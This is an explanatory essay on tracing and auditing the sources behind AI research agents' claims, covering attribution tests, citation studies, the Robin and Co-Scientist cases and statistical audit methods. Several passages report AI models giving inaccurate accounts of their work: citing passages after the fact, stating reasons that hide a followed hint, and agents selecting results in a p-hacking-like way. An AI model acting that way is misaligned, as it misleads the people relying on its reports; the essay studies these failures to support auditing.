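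When the data include every combination of passages, ordinary regression gives each passage a weight equal to the average log odds when it is included minus the average when it is left out. The weight is 2.57 − (−0.90), or 3.47, for A; 1.27 − 0.41, or 0.86, for B; and zero for C. LASSO would shrink the weights for A and B slightly. The sentence depended mostly on A, the greenhouse study, so a citation to A looks faithful and a citation to C does not.

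Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on summaries and answers written by two small models. With 32 removals, it matched or beat the alternatives at finding the sources whose removal made the original sentence less likely. One alternative, adding up the attention weights that control how much the model draws on each earlier word, worked nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so it is not a reliable substitute.

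A high score doesn't mean that the passage supports the sentence. If the model misread the greenhouse study and wrote that warm nights lengthen grain filling, the study would still get a high score, because the model drew the sentence from it. ContextCite is therefore useful alongside a separate support check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the highest-scoring sources than when it was given the whole context.

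ContextCite can miss a source's influence in longer reports because it calculates the probability of a sentence given everything the model has already written. The first sentence of the wheat report states that warm nights shorten grain filling, and the third begins "Shorter grain filling therefore". Removing the greenhouse passage may hardly change the third sentence's probability, even though its conclusion depends on that passage. A tester would also have to trace the dependence through the first sentence.

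### Passages that repeat each other

Removing one passage at a time fails when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose the grain-filling sentence has a probability of 95 per cent when the context includes A, B or both, but only 10 per cent when it includes neither. Removing either passage alone leaves the probability at 95 per cent, so both would appear irrelevant, although the sentence depends on having one of them.

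Random combinations deal with this better, because about a quarter of them leave out both passages. In this example, regression over every combination gives A and B a weight of 2.57 each. But the advantage shrinks with each additional passage that contains the fact. If five passages contain it, a random combination leaves out all of them only once in 32 times, and if ten do, once in 1,024. With ten passages, a test of 32 random combinations would almost never show what the model writes without the evidence.

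Real documents often repeat the same fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that, for half of the questions whose answer also appeared on another page, a standard search returned both pages in its top five. The researchers masked the marked evidence, only the copies, or every instance, and masked random lines of the same area as a control. Even after the full masking, the model still gave some of the answers because the value remained visible in a figure or a logo.

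A tester should group passages that state the same fact, then remove each group as a whole. If the agent's sentence depends on the group but not on any single passage in it, the agent had several adequate sources, and a citation to any one of them seems fair.

### Facts the model already knows

The model's memory acts like another copy of the source that nobody can remove. If the grain-filling sentence had a probability of 95 per cent with the greenhouse study and 93 per cent without it, the study's weight would be only about 0.36. That is close to the score of an irrelevant passage, even though the study fully supports the sentence.

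In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this by comparing models before and after training them on some of the material. They ranked the same passages for both versions with ContextCite and three other methods. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They also tried to use the scores to tell whether the model already knew the information in each passage, and concluded that the methods couldn't do this.

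Trinh and colleagues regard the changing scores as a failure, because they think a passage that helps to answer the question should keep its score whatever the model knows. This is reasonable when choosing which evidence to keep, but in a test of faithfulness the score should fall when the model no longer needs the passage. A low score can mean either that the passage doesn't help to answer the question or that the model didn't need it. Running the prompt with no passages helps to distinguish the two, because it shows whether the model could have written the sentence unaided.

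### Moving a citation by planting words

Wallat and colleagues tested the citation instead of the sentence. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to cite documents. After the model answered a question from five passages, they took a short phrase from the answer that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a passage the model had not cited for that phrase. They then ran the model again. A model that cites the passages it works from should not start citing the altered one.

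When Wallat and colleagues added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document for it in 12 per cent of cases. The figure was 57 per cent for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for passages it had cited for something else. These rates cover only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. The researchers say that up to 57 per cent of citations are post-rationalized, but this overstates the result. The test measures how often the model cites a document for a phrase added to it, and the original citations may have been faithful.

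*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

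They also checked how often the model would have cited each passage without the added words. It never cited the passages that it had not cited before. For passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, a simple count of citations gave rates of 79 to 90 per cent after planting and 100 per cent without it. These high rates came entirely from how they had selected the passages. When they counted only the citation on the sentence in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

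Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. These are the shares of citations that moved to a previously uncited passage:

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
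| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was clearly better than the original model, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. This makes sense, because the training rewarded the answer and gave no credit for citing the right passage. However, the agents worked from five fixed passages, so the result may not hold when they do their own searches. The study could also have missed differences smaller than about seven points.

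Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. For the original model, 145 of 1,123 citations moved, or about one in eight, and again only after someone had planted words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model might cite the altered passage because it now contains the words of the claim, but they did not check any cases by hand to see how often this happens. Matching words seem the most likely explanation in the Joker example, because the added fragment doesn't name a film or a role. But the model could still have taken the answer from the Ledger article, so the test is better evidence of how it chose the citation than of where the answer came from.

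### Reading the model's internal activations

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. They ran each question once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated one. They then copied selected activations (numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

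Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. Both runs contained the same question, but copying the activations at "Uganda" in that question from one run to the other could restore or break the citation. The activations at the answer word mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. The dependence on matching names fits the planting experiments, in which a few matching words could attract a citation.

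They suggest that the model may choose citations through a process that runs in parallel with the one that produces the answer. That is plausible, but they did not map how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. They also studied only one fairly small model, mostly with one document at a time.

A simpler approach is to ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev and colleagues tested what determines the model's reply to this question. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results in a cache and uses them to process later words. When they removed or replaced the document's cached results after the model had answered, the reply never changed. When they instead replaced the cached results for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same wording but a different document, every reply changed to match that run.

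The reply therefore depends on something left over from producing the answer, not just on a new comparison of the answer with the document. This is somewhat encouraging, but Afendulev and colleagues can't tell whether the stored state reflects the model's use of the document or only the document's availability. They don't claim that such replies are generally reliable. In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator that has only a researcher's notes wouldn't have the stored state, so its account of where a claim in the notes came from deserves even less trust.

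Other methods look directly for signs of memory in the model's internal states. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes detectors that use these states to infer whether an output came from the context or from training. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) examines whether the states differ when the model saw the supplied document in training. Its researchers stress that their measure does not establish which source the model used for any single answer, since a model may have seen a document in training and still work from the copy in its prompt.

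### Claims that web-search agents leave uncited

Outside researchers can compare a commercial agent's claims with the pages it found, even though they usually can't remove passages from its prompt or inspect its activations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* made this comparison for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using conversations donated by 613 users and new responses to 1,000 opening prompts from such conversations. The study's LLM judge agreed with human annotators in 93 per cent of sampled cases.

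The citation right after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 per cent of cases, and other citations in the same response supported many more claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 per cent of claims were supported only by search results that the response never cited. At least 15 to 20 per cent had no support in either the citations or the uncited results. In ChatGPT's responses, claims supported by the adjacent citation scored 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy, those supported only by uncited results scored 3.33, and those with no support scored 2.84.

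The researchers suggest that the unsupported claims may come from the models' training. Some probably do, but others could be the agent's own inferences. Even when a page supports a claim, the model could have written the claim from memory. The safest conclusion is that the agents often had a suitable page and did not cite it. An agent could correct this by checking its uncited claims against its search results before it answers.

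### The cost of testing a long run

The removal tests take fairly little compute for one finished answer. A single pass through the model gives the probability of every word in the response, so 32 passes can score all its sentences. More exhaustive methods soon become impractical. Shapley values, for example, average a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for small numbers of documents, and ten documents already have 1,024 possible combinations.

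A research agent is much harder to test, because a passage it finds early affects what it searches for later. To measure the full effect of removing that passage, a tester has to rerun everything that followed. If a Kosmos run takes 12 hours, 32 reruns done one after another would take 16 days. Removing each of its 1,500 papers in turn would take about two years. In each rerun, the agent might also find other papers and write different sentences, so there may be no matching sentence to compare.

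A more realistic approach is to save the exact prompt from each step and test only the most important claims. For the grain-filling sentence, a tester would remove the relevant note from the orchestrator's prompt, then the searcher's summary from the researcher's prompt, and then the greenhouse passage from the searcher's prompt. At 32 passes per step, this takes 96 passes. The test can show whether the passage's content reached the report, but it misses any effect the passage had on the direction of the research. A paper that led the agent to look into early-flowering wheat could have shaped the report's last sentence and still score zero when tested on the step that wrote it.

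## Recording where an idea came from when the agent listed many candidates

The agent may have found the early-flowering hypothesis in the wheat report by having a model list 30 possible remedies and keeping the most promising one. Any papers cited for the hypothesis would then justify keeping it without explaining why the model listed it. Robin, which FutureHouse built before Kosmos, shows how this happens in practice.

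### Robin's search for an eye treatment

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) describes an AI system's search for an existing drug that might treat dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. The user gave the system, also called Robin, only the name of the disease. Robin's literature agents, which use PaperQA2, reviewed 151 papers, and OpenAI's o4-mini proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease, each with a way to test drugs on cells. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells. Cells in this layer swallow debris, a process called phagocytosis, and do so less well in people with dry AMD.

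Robin then looked for drugs that would increase phagocytosis:

1. A literature agent reviewed about 400 papers on phagocytosis and on treatments for dry AMD.
2. o4-mini received this review and listed 30 drugs, with a hypothesis and some reasoning for each.
3. Another literature agent wrote a report on each drug, including its limitations.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the reports in pairs. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, of which Robin picked 300 at random, and a statistical model turned the results into a ranking.
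5. The researchers tested drugs from the top of the ranking on cells, and Robin's data analysis agent processed the measurements.

One of these drugs, Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme Rho kinase (ROCK), increased phagocytosis. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Robin's agent calculated a 7.5-fold increase and a human analyst calculated 1.75-fold. Neither figure shows that the drug would help a patient.

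In the podcast interview *Automating Science* (Latent Space, 2026), the hosts asked Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse and Edison Scientific, whether a trace showed where the hypothesis came from. White described the links from sentences to pages and from results to lines of code, but he said the original idea of trying ROCK inhibitors was "basically enumeration". His theory was that a system that can't be smarter can still try more ideas and then filter them.

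Robin differs less from Google's Co-Scientist than White suggests. He says that Co-Scientist has language models rank the ideas, whereas Robin filters them by literature search and data analysis. But a language model also ranked Robin's ideas before the first experiment, although it did so by comparing reports on the literature. Data from the experiments only affected the second list.

The ranking was also a poor guide to what would work. FutureHouse had designed the judge's instructions to match experts' preferences, and on average 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. But White told Latent Space that the hypothesis people thought best was not the one that succeeded, and that beyond rough agreement on the top ten, their opinions were mostly noise. This was one search for one disease, but it is a reason not to treat a high score as evidence that an idea is true.

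### Which steps have a source

Most of Robin's steps leave something a reader can check, but the records answer different questions:

| Step | Record | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing phagocytosis | Papers and ranked reports on ten mechanisms | Why Robin looked for drugs that increase it |
| Listing 30 drugs | The prompt, the literature review and the model's response | What the model received and wrote, but not why it named these drugs |
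| Evaluating each drug | A report on the literature | Why the drug seemed worth keeping |
| Ranking the drugs | The results of 300 comparisons | Why the drug came near the top |
| Testing the drugs | Cell measurements and an analysis notebook | Whether the drug increased phagocytosis |

The prompt required o4-mini to give the name of each drug first, then the hypothesis, then the reasoning. Because the model wrote the reasoning after it had named the drug, the reasoning may not explain why the model listed that drug.

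Ghareeb and colleagues later looked for the basis of the choice and found that Robin's search had included a single paper in which Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in cells from human donors. This paper is an obvious candidate for the origin of the idea, but o4-mini's training data may also have covered ROCK inhibitors. A removal test on the listing prompt could help distinguish these two sources, but Ghareeb and colleagues do not report one.

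Even if the paper made a difference, the length of the list would be part of the explanation. A drug with a 5 per cent chance of filling each place, independently of the others, would have a 79 per cent chance of appearing somewhere in a list of 30.

Why Robin proposed ripasudil is easier to explain. By then it already had the results for Y-27632, which acts on the same enzyme. A reader can therefore see how Robin got from Y-27632 to ripasudil, but not how it arrived at Y-27632.

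### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have a standard reply to worries about where ideas come from, based on a distinction Hans Reichenbach made in 1938 between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) and the context of justification (the evidence for it). The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves, and the dream made no difference. Similarly, whether Y-27632 increases phagocytosis doesn't depend on what led o4-mini to list it.

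This is a good reply to anyone who would dismiss an idea because a model picked it from a list. But the origin of an idea can also affect how strong the evidence for it is. Suppose o4-mini listed Y-27632 because of the paper on donor cells, and the later report cited that paper as evidence for the drug. A reader might count the model's suggestion and the paper as two reasons to believe in the drug, when there is only one. Data can cause the same problem. If the wheat agent thought of early flowering because it noticed a pattern in the 212 trials, it can't use those trials to test the idea.

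The reply also doesn't help with novelty or credit, because an experiment can show that an idea is correct but not whether it is new or who had it first.

### Testing 20 false hypotheses

The strength of a result also depends on how many ideas the agent tested. Suppose an agent tests 20 hypotheses that are all false, and that each test has a 5 per cent chance of giving a positive result by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success is:

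```
1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64
```

An agent that reports only its successes would therefore have something to report 64 per cent of the time, even though none of its ideas were true. The risk grows quickly with the number of tests:

| False hypotheses tested | Chance of at least one apparent success | Average number of apparent successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
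| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 |

Some true hypotheses on the list would help, but only partly. If two of the 20 are true and the test detects a true one 80 per cent of the time, the agent will find an average of 1.6 true effects and 0.9 false ones, so more than a third of its successes will be false.

The calculation counts the hypotheses the agent tested on data, not all the ones it listed. If a literature search cuts 30 ideas to five before anyone looks at the data, the count is five. But if the agent uses the same dataset to choose among the 30 and to confirm the one it chose, the count is 30.

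One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5 per cent by 20 gives 0.25 per cent per test, which lowers the chance of any false success to about 5 per cent. Another is to repeat each successful test on new data. A false hypothesis then has to pass both tests by chance, and the probability that any of the 20 does so is also about 5 per cent. An agent can use either remedy only if it has a count of the tests it ran.

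That number is hard to establish for Robin because the published accounts differ. Ghareeb and colleagues write that the team tested five candidates in the first round and ten in the second. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) give ten for the first round in FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*. The preprint lists concentrations for 21 substances, which fits 20 candidates, ten in each round, because one candidate was a pair of drugs.

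Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the ROCK result, because two drugs that block the same enzyme increased phagocytosis in separate rounds, and earlier work had found the same effect. The number of candidates matters more for KL001, an experimental drug that affects the daily rhythm of cells. Robin also proposed it for dry AMD, and FutureHouse knows of no earlier proposal of that mechanism.

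In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) found that two research agents have this kind of selection built in. They gave five candidate outputs to each agent's reward function, which scores finished work. They then reversed the ranking of the final test results but left the training and validation results unchanged. The systems favoured the outputs that now did best on the final test, whereas an unbiased system would have kept choosing in the same way. They compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the ones that worked.

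### Ideas that match published work

Robin's instructions asked for drugs that were new for the disease. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the FutureHouse team said they knew of nobody else who had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD. White has since told Latent Space that a master's thesis from around 2012 proposed the mechanism on about page 38. He suspects the student meant to type wet AMD, a different form of the disease, but concedes that the thesis may be an earlier example. A sentence in an old thesis is easy to miss, so a claim of novelty should come with a list of the databases and queries the agent used.

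Matches with published work may be common. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language technology to assume that 50 research documents written by AI were plagiarised and to look for the originals. Ten were papers by the AI Scientist, and four were showcase proposals from an earlier study in which experts had rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi generated the other 36 with that study's software.

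A document counted as plagiarised if its method matched one or two papers point by point, or if much of it combined two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed, and the authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24 per cent of the documents. The figure is 36 per cent if it includes six more cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors.

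One of the showcase proposals was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a way to estimate how confident a language model should be. Its method matched a 2023 paper step by step, but it used the term "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in the earlier study had not noticed the match, probably because they were rating the proposal's novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source.

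The software had its own filter for old ideas, which searched Semantic Scholar and discarded proposals that closely matched a paper. It removed only about 1 per cent of them. To find out why such filters fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals, then measured how often two models recognised the copies:

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
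| The original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its training | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models recognised copies well when given the original, so the main difficulty is finding the original. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi tested them on.

The 24 per cent figure needs some caution. Gupta and Pruthi did not have the experts examine human proposals under the same instructions, so nobody knows how many human proposals would have failed. Telling experts to assume plagiarism may also have led them to find too much. The published counts imply that source authors judged 18 accusations and lowered the scores of six below the threshold.

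"Plagiarism" also suggests that the model took the idea from the paper, which similarity alone can't show. Gupta and Pruthi say the resemblance may mean that the model has learned to disguise existing work, but the model could also have arrived at a similar method by combining common techniques. The software retrieves papers before the model suggests ideas, so a log of those papers would narrow this down. If the matching paper was among them, the proposal should have cited it; otherwise, the idea may have come from training or coincidence.

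Longer lists don't solve the problem, because the ideas soon repeat. The earlier study generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct. Gupta and Pruthi got 138 distinct ideas from only 500.

### The dispute over Co-Scientist and phage tails

Google's Co-Scientist also lists many hypotheses, and its best-known result raises the question of how much it drew on earlier work. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on phage satellites, which are stretches of DNA that live in bacteria and spread with the help of phages (viruses that infect bacteria). Researchers asked Co-Scientist how one family of satellites, which makes its own protein shells, can occur in many bacterial species. It proposed that the satellites use tails from different phages, which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria. The researchers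 had already found this in the laboratory but had not published it.

Gottweis and colleagues say that Co-Scientist proposed the mechanism independently. Critics objected that much of the answer was already public, because the same research group had published a paper in 2023 on how these satellites take tails from phages. Co-Scientist can search the web, so it may have had access to the paper. Inferring that the satellites take tails from phages that infect other species still required some reasoning, but less than "independently" suggests.

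The system probably did not have the unpublished result, but it may have used the group's earlier research. The question also helped, because the people who asked it knew that it had an interesting answer. The full prompt, the search results and the complete list of hypotheses would show how much the system added.

In a separate evaluation, experts rated the novelty of Co-Scientist's ideas at an average of 3.64 out of 5. They judged novelty to the best of their knowledge, and Gupta and Pruthi's study shows how easily experts can miss a source when they aren't looking for one.

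### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

A similar dispute began in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidates, which Anthropic narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase.

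Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, reports that he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished paper on the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system.

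The idea could have reached the agents in several ways:

| Possible origin | What is known | What would help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA databases | The agents wrote their own software to search them | The agents' code, logs and lists of candidates |
| Mestre's conversations with Claude | Mestre shared unpublished findings; Anthropic denies training on such material | An independent check of the training data |
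| Public documents | A company filed a patent in 2023 that included the enzymes, with Mestre as a co-inventor | A search of the training data and of anything the agents retrieved |
| Anthropic's scientists | They supplied five example enzymes but did not publish their exact prompts | The prompts |

Mestre was struck that Anthropic's agents had analysed the same 2022 experiment as his group. The experiment recorded the RNA of microbes infected with the relevant kind of virus, so anyone who found these genes would have had good reason to look at it. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic relied on his work than it may seem. Mestre accepts that coincidences happen and says he can't be sure that Anthropic did so, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial either.

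Mestre's claim to have found the system first doesn't depend on where Claude's idea came from. If his records are accurate, his group knew about these enzymes before Anthropic's agents did, whether or not Claude drew on his work. The origin of the idea matters for the separate claim that the AI made the discovery on its own.

### What an agent can record

An agent can't record why a model thought of an idea, but it can record almost everything around that step. For the early-flowering idea, a useful record might look like this:

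```
prompt:        List 30 ways to reduce yield loss from warm nights
model:         name, version and settings
context:       12 passages, each with an identifier
candidates:    all 30, in the order the model wrote them
idea 17:       Grow varieties that flower two weeks earlier
literature:    3 passages in favour, 1 against
ranking:       8 wins in 10 comparisons, second place
data tests:    4 ideas tested, idea 17 not among them
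rejected:      29 ideas, each with the filter that removed it
final choice:  made by the user from the top three
```

The record needs to include the rejected ideas, because without them a reader can't count the tests or see whether a filter removed every idea that conflicted with the report's conclusion. It should also cover earlier runs on the same question.

The order of the candidates matters because models can favour whatever comes first. When Luo and colleagues asked a research agent called Agent Laboratory to choose four datasets from a list of 20, over 80 per cent of its choices were among the first four on the list, however hard those datasets were.

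The agent should save the exact prompt it sent. Robin's published prompt requires a single drug and forbids combinations, yet one candidate the researchers tested combined two drugs, AICAR and TUDCA. The model may have ignored the instruction, someone may have combined two candidates, or the run may have used a different version of the prompt. A saved copy of the prompt and response would show which of these happened.

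Luo and colleagues also measured how much such records help. They had a language model look for four problems in the output of research agents, including selective reporting. It was right 53.7 per cent of the time with only the finished papers, barely better than guessing, and 81.5 per cent with the full logs and code. Luo and colleagues had deliberately created some of the problems and balanced the good and bad examples, so the accuracy could differ on ordinary papers.

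### Searching the training data

If the idea wasn't in the prompt or the search results, it may have come from the model's training. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for evidence of this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds long stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

This can reveal a copied sentence, but it can miss an idea that has been completely reworded. For example, a search for matching text would probably not connect "resonance graph" with "weighted adjacency matrix". A match doesn't show that the document caused the response, because the same phrase may appear in thousands of other documents. The tool also needs the full training data, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for the models that Robin used.

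Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how an output would change if one training document had counted slightly more during training. The usual formula is:

```
influence(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)
```

*z* is the document, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *f* measures the output of interest, such as the log probability that the model lists Y-27632. *L* is the model's error on the document, and ∇ is a quantity's rate of change as the parameters change. *H* is the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the parameters would move. A document gets a high score if giving it more weight in training would move the parameters in a direction that makes the output more likely.

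The method can therefore identify a document that shares no wording with the output. But *H* is far too large to calculate exactly for a big language model, so researchers approximate it, and scoring every training document would take a lot of computation. The result also estimates the effect of slightly changing a document's weight, and may be wrong about the effect of removing the document. If thousands of documents discuss ROCK inhibitors, each may have only a tiny influence, and no single paper would be the source of the idea.

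These methods can suggest documents that may have contributed to an idea, but neither can show that an idea is original, because either could miss a source.

### Asking the model

Asking the model why it listed a drug may not reveal where the idea came from. For Y-27632, its explanation would probably be that the drug blocks ROCK, that this affects the cell's internal skeleton, and that phagocytosis depends on that skeleton. All of this could be true without being the reason the model listed the drug. The explanation could be the same whether the model took the idea from the donor-cell paper, took it from its training data, or listed the drug to fill the last of 30 places.

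The reply is even weaker evidence in a new conversation, where the model has only the text of the list. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is better evidence, but still incomplete. When researchers hid a hint in the prompt, models often followed the hint but gave other reasons for their answers.

A model's account of where an idea came from can still be a useful lead. If it mentions a particular paper, a tester can check whether that paper was in the prompt and, if so, remove it, rerun the agent and see whether the idea still appears on the list.

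## Auditing a finished report

A scientist, reviewer or editor who receives an agent's report rarely has time to check every link. At four minutes each, 400 links would take almost 27 hours. They should first fully check the claims that the conclusion depends on, then check a random sample of the rest.

### Claims the conclusion depends on

The first job is to list every claim that would undermine the main conclusion if it were false. The wheat report concludes that shorter grain filling probably accounts for much of the yield lost to warm nights. That depends on at least five claims:

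| Claim | Link in the report | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm nights shorten grain filling | Greenhouse study | Read the passage and the study's methods |
| Yields were 4.1 per cent lower per degree | Script and results file | Follow the number back to the data and re-run the script |
| Nights in the trials were warm enough for the greenhouse result to apply | None | Count the trial nights above 20 °C |
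| Losing four to seven days of grain filling costs roughly that much yield | None | Look for a study that measured it |
| The trials with warm nights were not also the dry ones | None | Compare rainfall across the trials |

Three of the five have no link because they are unstated in the report. A reviewer who only followed links would miss them, so the reviewer has to start the list from the conclusion rather than the citations.

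A full check of a claim from the literature includes a neutral search for studies that found the opposite. The reviewer can ask the authors for evidence for an unstated claim. If one of these claims fails, the reviewer can send the report back without checking anything else.

### A random sample of the other links

A program should look up every reference, because a sample easily misses rare faults. Suppose a full-length version of the wheat report has 400 other links, and four of them lead to invented papers. A random sample of 60 would miss all four about 52 per cent of the time. Programs can also compare the report's numbers with the agent's files.

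Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes longer, so the reviewer does this only for a sample of links. A program should choose the sample, since people tend to pick papers that are short, free or familiar. The reviewer should decide beforehand what counts as support.

Suppose the reviewer checks 60 links and finds that 54 support their claims. The support rate is 90 per cent, but another sample could have given a different result. With *p* for the rate, *n* for the number of links checked and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95 per cent interval (the Wilson interval) is:

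```
( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

This gives roughly 80 to 95 per cent of links supported, so between 20 and 80 of the 400 may lack support. Even a perfect sample would leave some doubt, because if 20 of the 400 links were unsupported, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 4 per cent of the time.

The reviewer should sample separately within each kind of claim. In this invented audit, the reviewer drew 15 per cent of each kind:

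| Kind of claim | Links | Checked | Supported | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the literature | 240 | 36 | 34 | 94% | 82–98% |
| Number from an analysis | 120 | 18 | 17 | 94% | 74–99% |
| Interpretation | 40 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 19–81% |
| All | 400 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 80–95% |

Interpretations did worst, as they did in the Kosmos accuracy study, but six links are too few to show how bad they are, so the sensible next step is to check the other 34. A reviewer who checks a larger share of one kind must weight each kind by its share of the 400 links when calculating the overall rate.

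### Why 90 per cent says little about the main claim

If the reviewer had skipped the first step and left the most important claim among the 400 links, the sample would have had only a 15 per cent chance of including it. If the sample missed it, the reviewer would have judged that claim by the results for other claims, most of which are background facts that are easy to support.

A rate of 90 per cent also doesn't mean the main claim has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If the main claim is an interpretation, the best available rate for interpretations is 50 per cent, with a very wide interval. The main claim may also depend on several others, any of which could be wrong.

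The average also counts every failure equally. Six unsupported links could all be careless citations in the introduction, or could include the only evidence for advising farmers to change varieties. The reviewer should therefore judge each claim the conclusion depends on separately, and report the sample rate only for the rest.

### The Auditable Autonomous Research standard

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easily a reader can audit an agent's report. Together they form the Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard:

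| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to their sources, divided by all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Pairs of a claim and a cited source in which the support exceeds a set threshold, divided by all such pairs |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports, divided by all such conflicts |
| Audit effort | The average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

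In the invented audit, provenance soundness is 54/60, or 0.90, if every link counts as a citation. Rasheed and colleagues define sources as external documents, so under their definition only the literature links would count, and soundness would be 34/36, or 0.94.

The reviewer can't calculate coverage from the 60 links, because a claim without a link could not be in that sample. Suppose the reviewer also picks 50 claims at random from the text. Forty have a complete path, six have no link, and four link to a notebook whose data file is missing. Coverage is then 40/50, or 0.80. As with citation precision and recall, it makes sense to report both soundness and coverage, because an agent could raise its soundness just by deleting weak citations.

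Contradiction transparency is harder to calculate because someone has to find all the conflicts first. The formula counts pairs of conflicting sources. If eight studies found shorter grain filling and two found no effect, there are 16 such pairs. A report that discussed only one of the two dissenting studies would score 8/16, or 0.5. If the agent had never retrieved the dissenting studies, there would be no pairs to count and therefore no score, even though the report would be more misleading.

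Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path, as a quick substitute for timing an expert. This count could be a poor guide, because a path with a single link to a 40-page paper is short but still slow to check.

Under one definition, an agent is auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. This comparison becomes unfair as agents get faster, because an agent that halved its writing time could fail the test even if its report was no harder to check. A fairer test would compare the checking time with the time a person would need to do the research.

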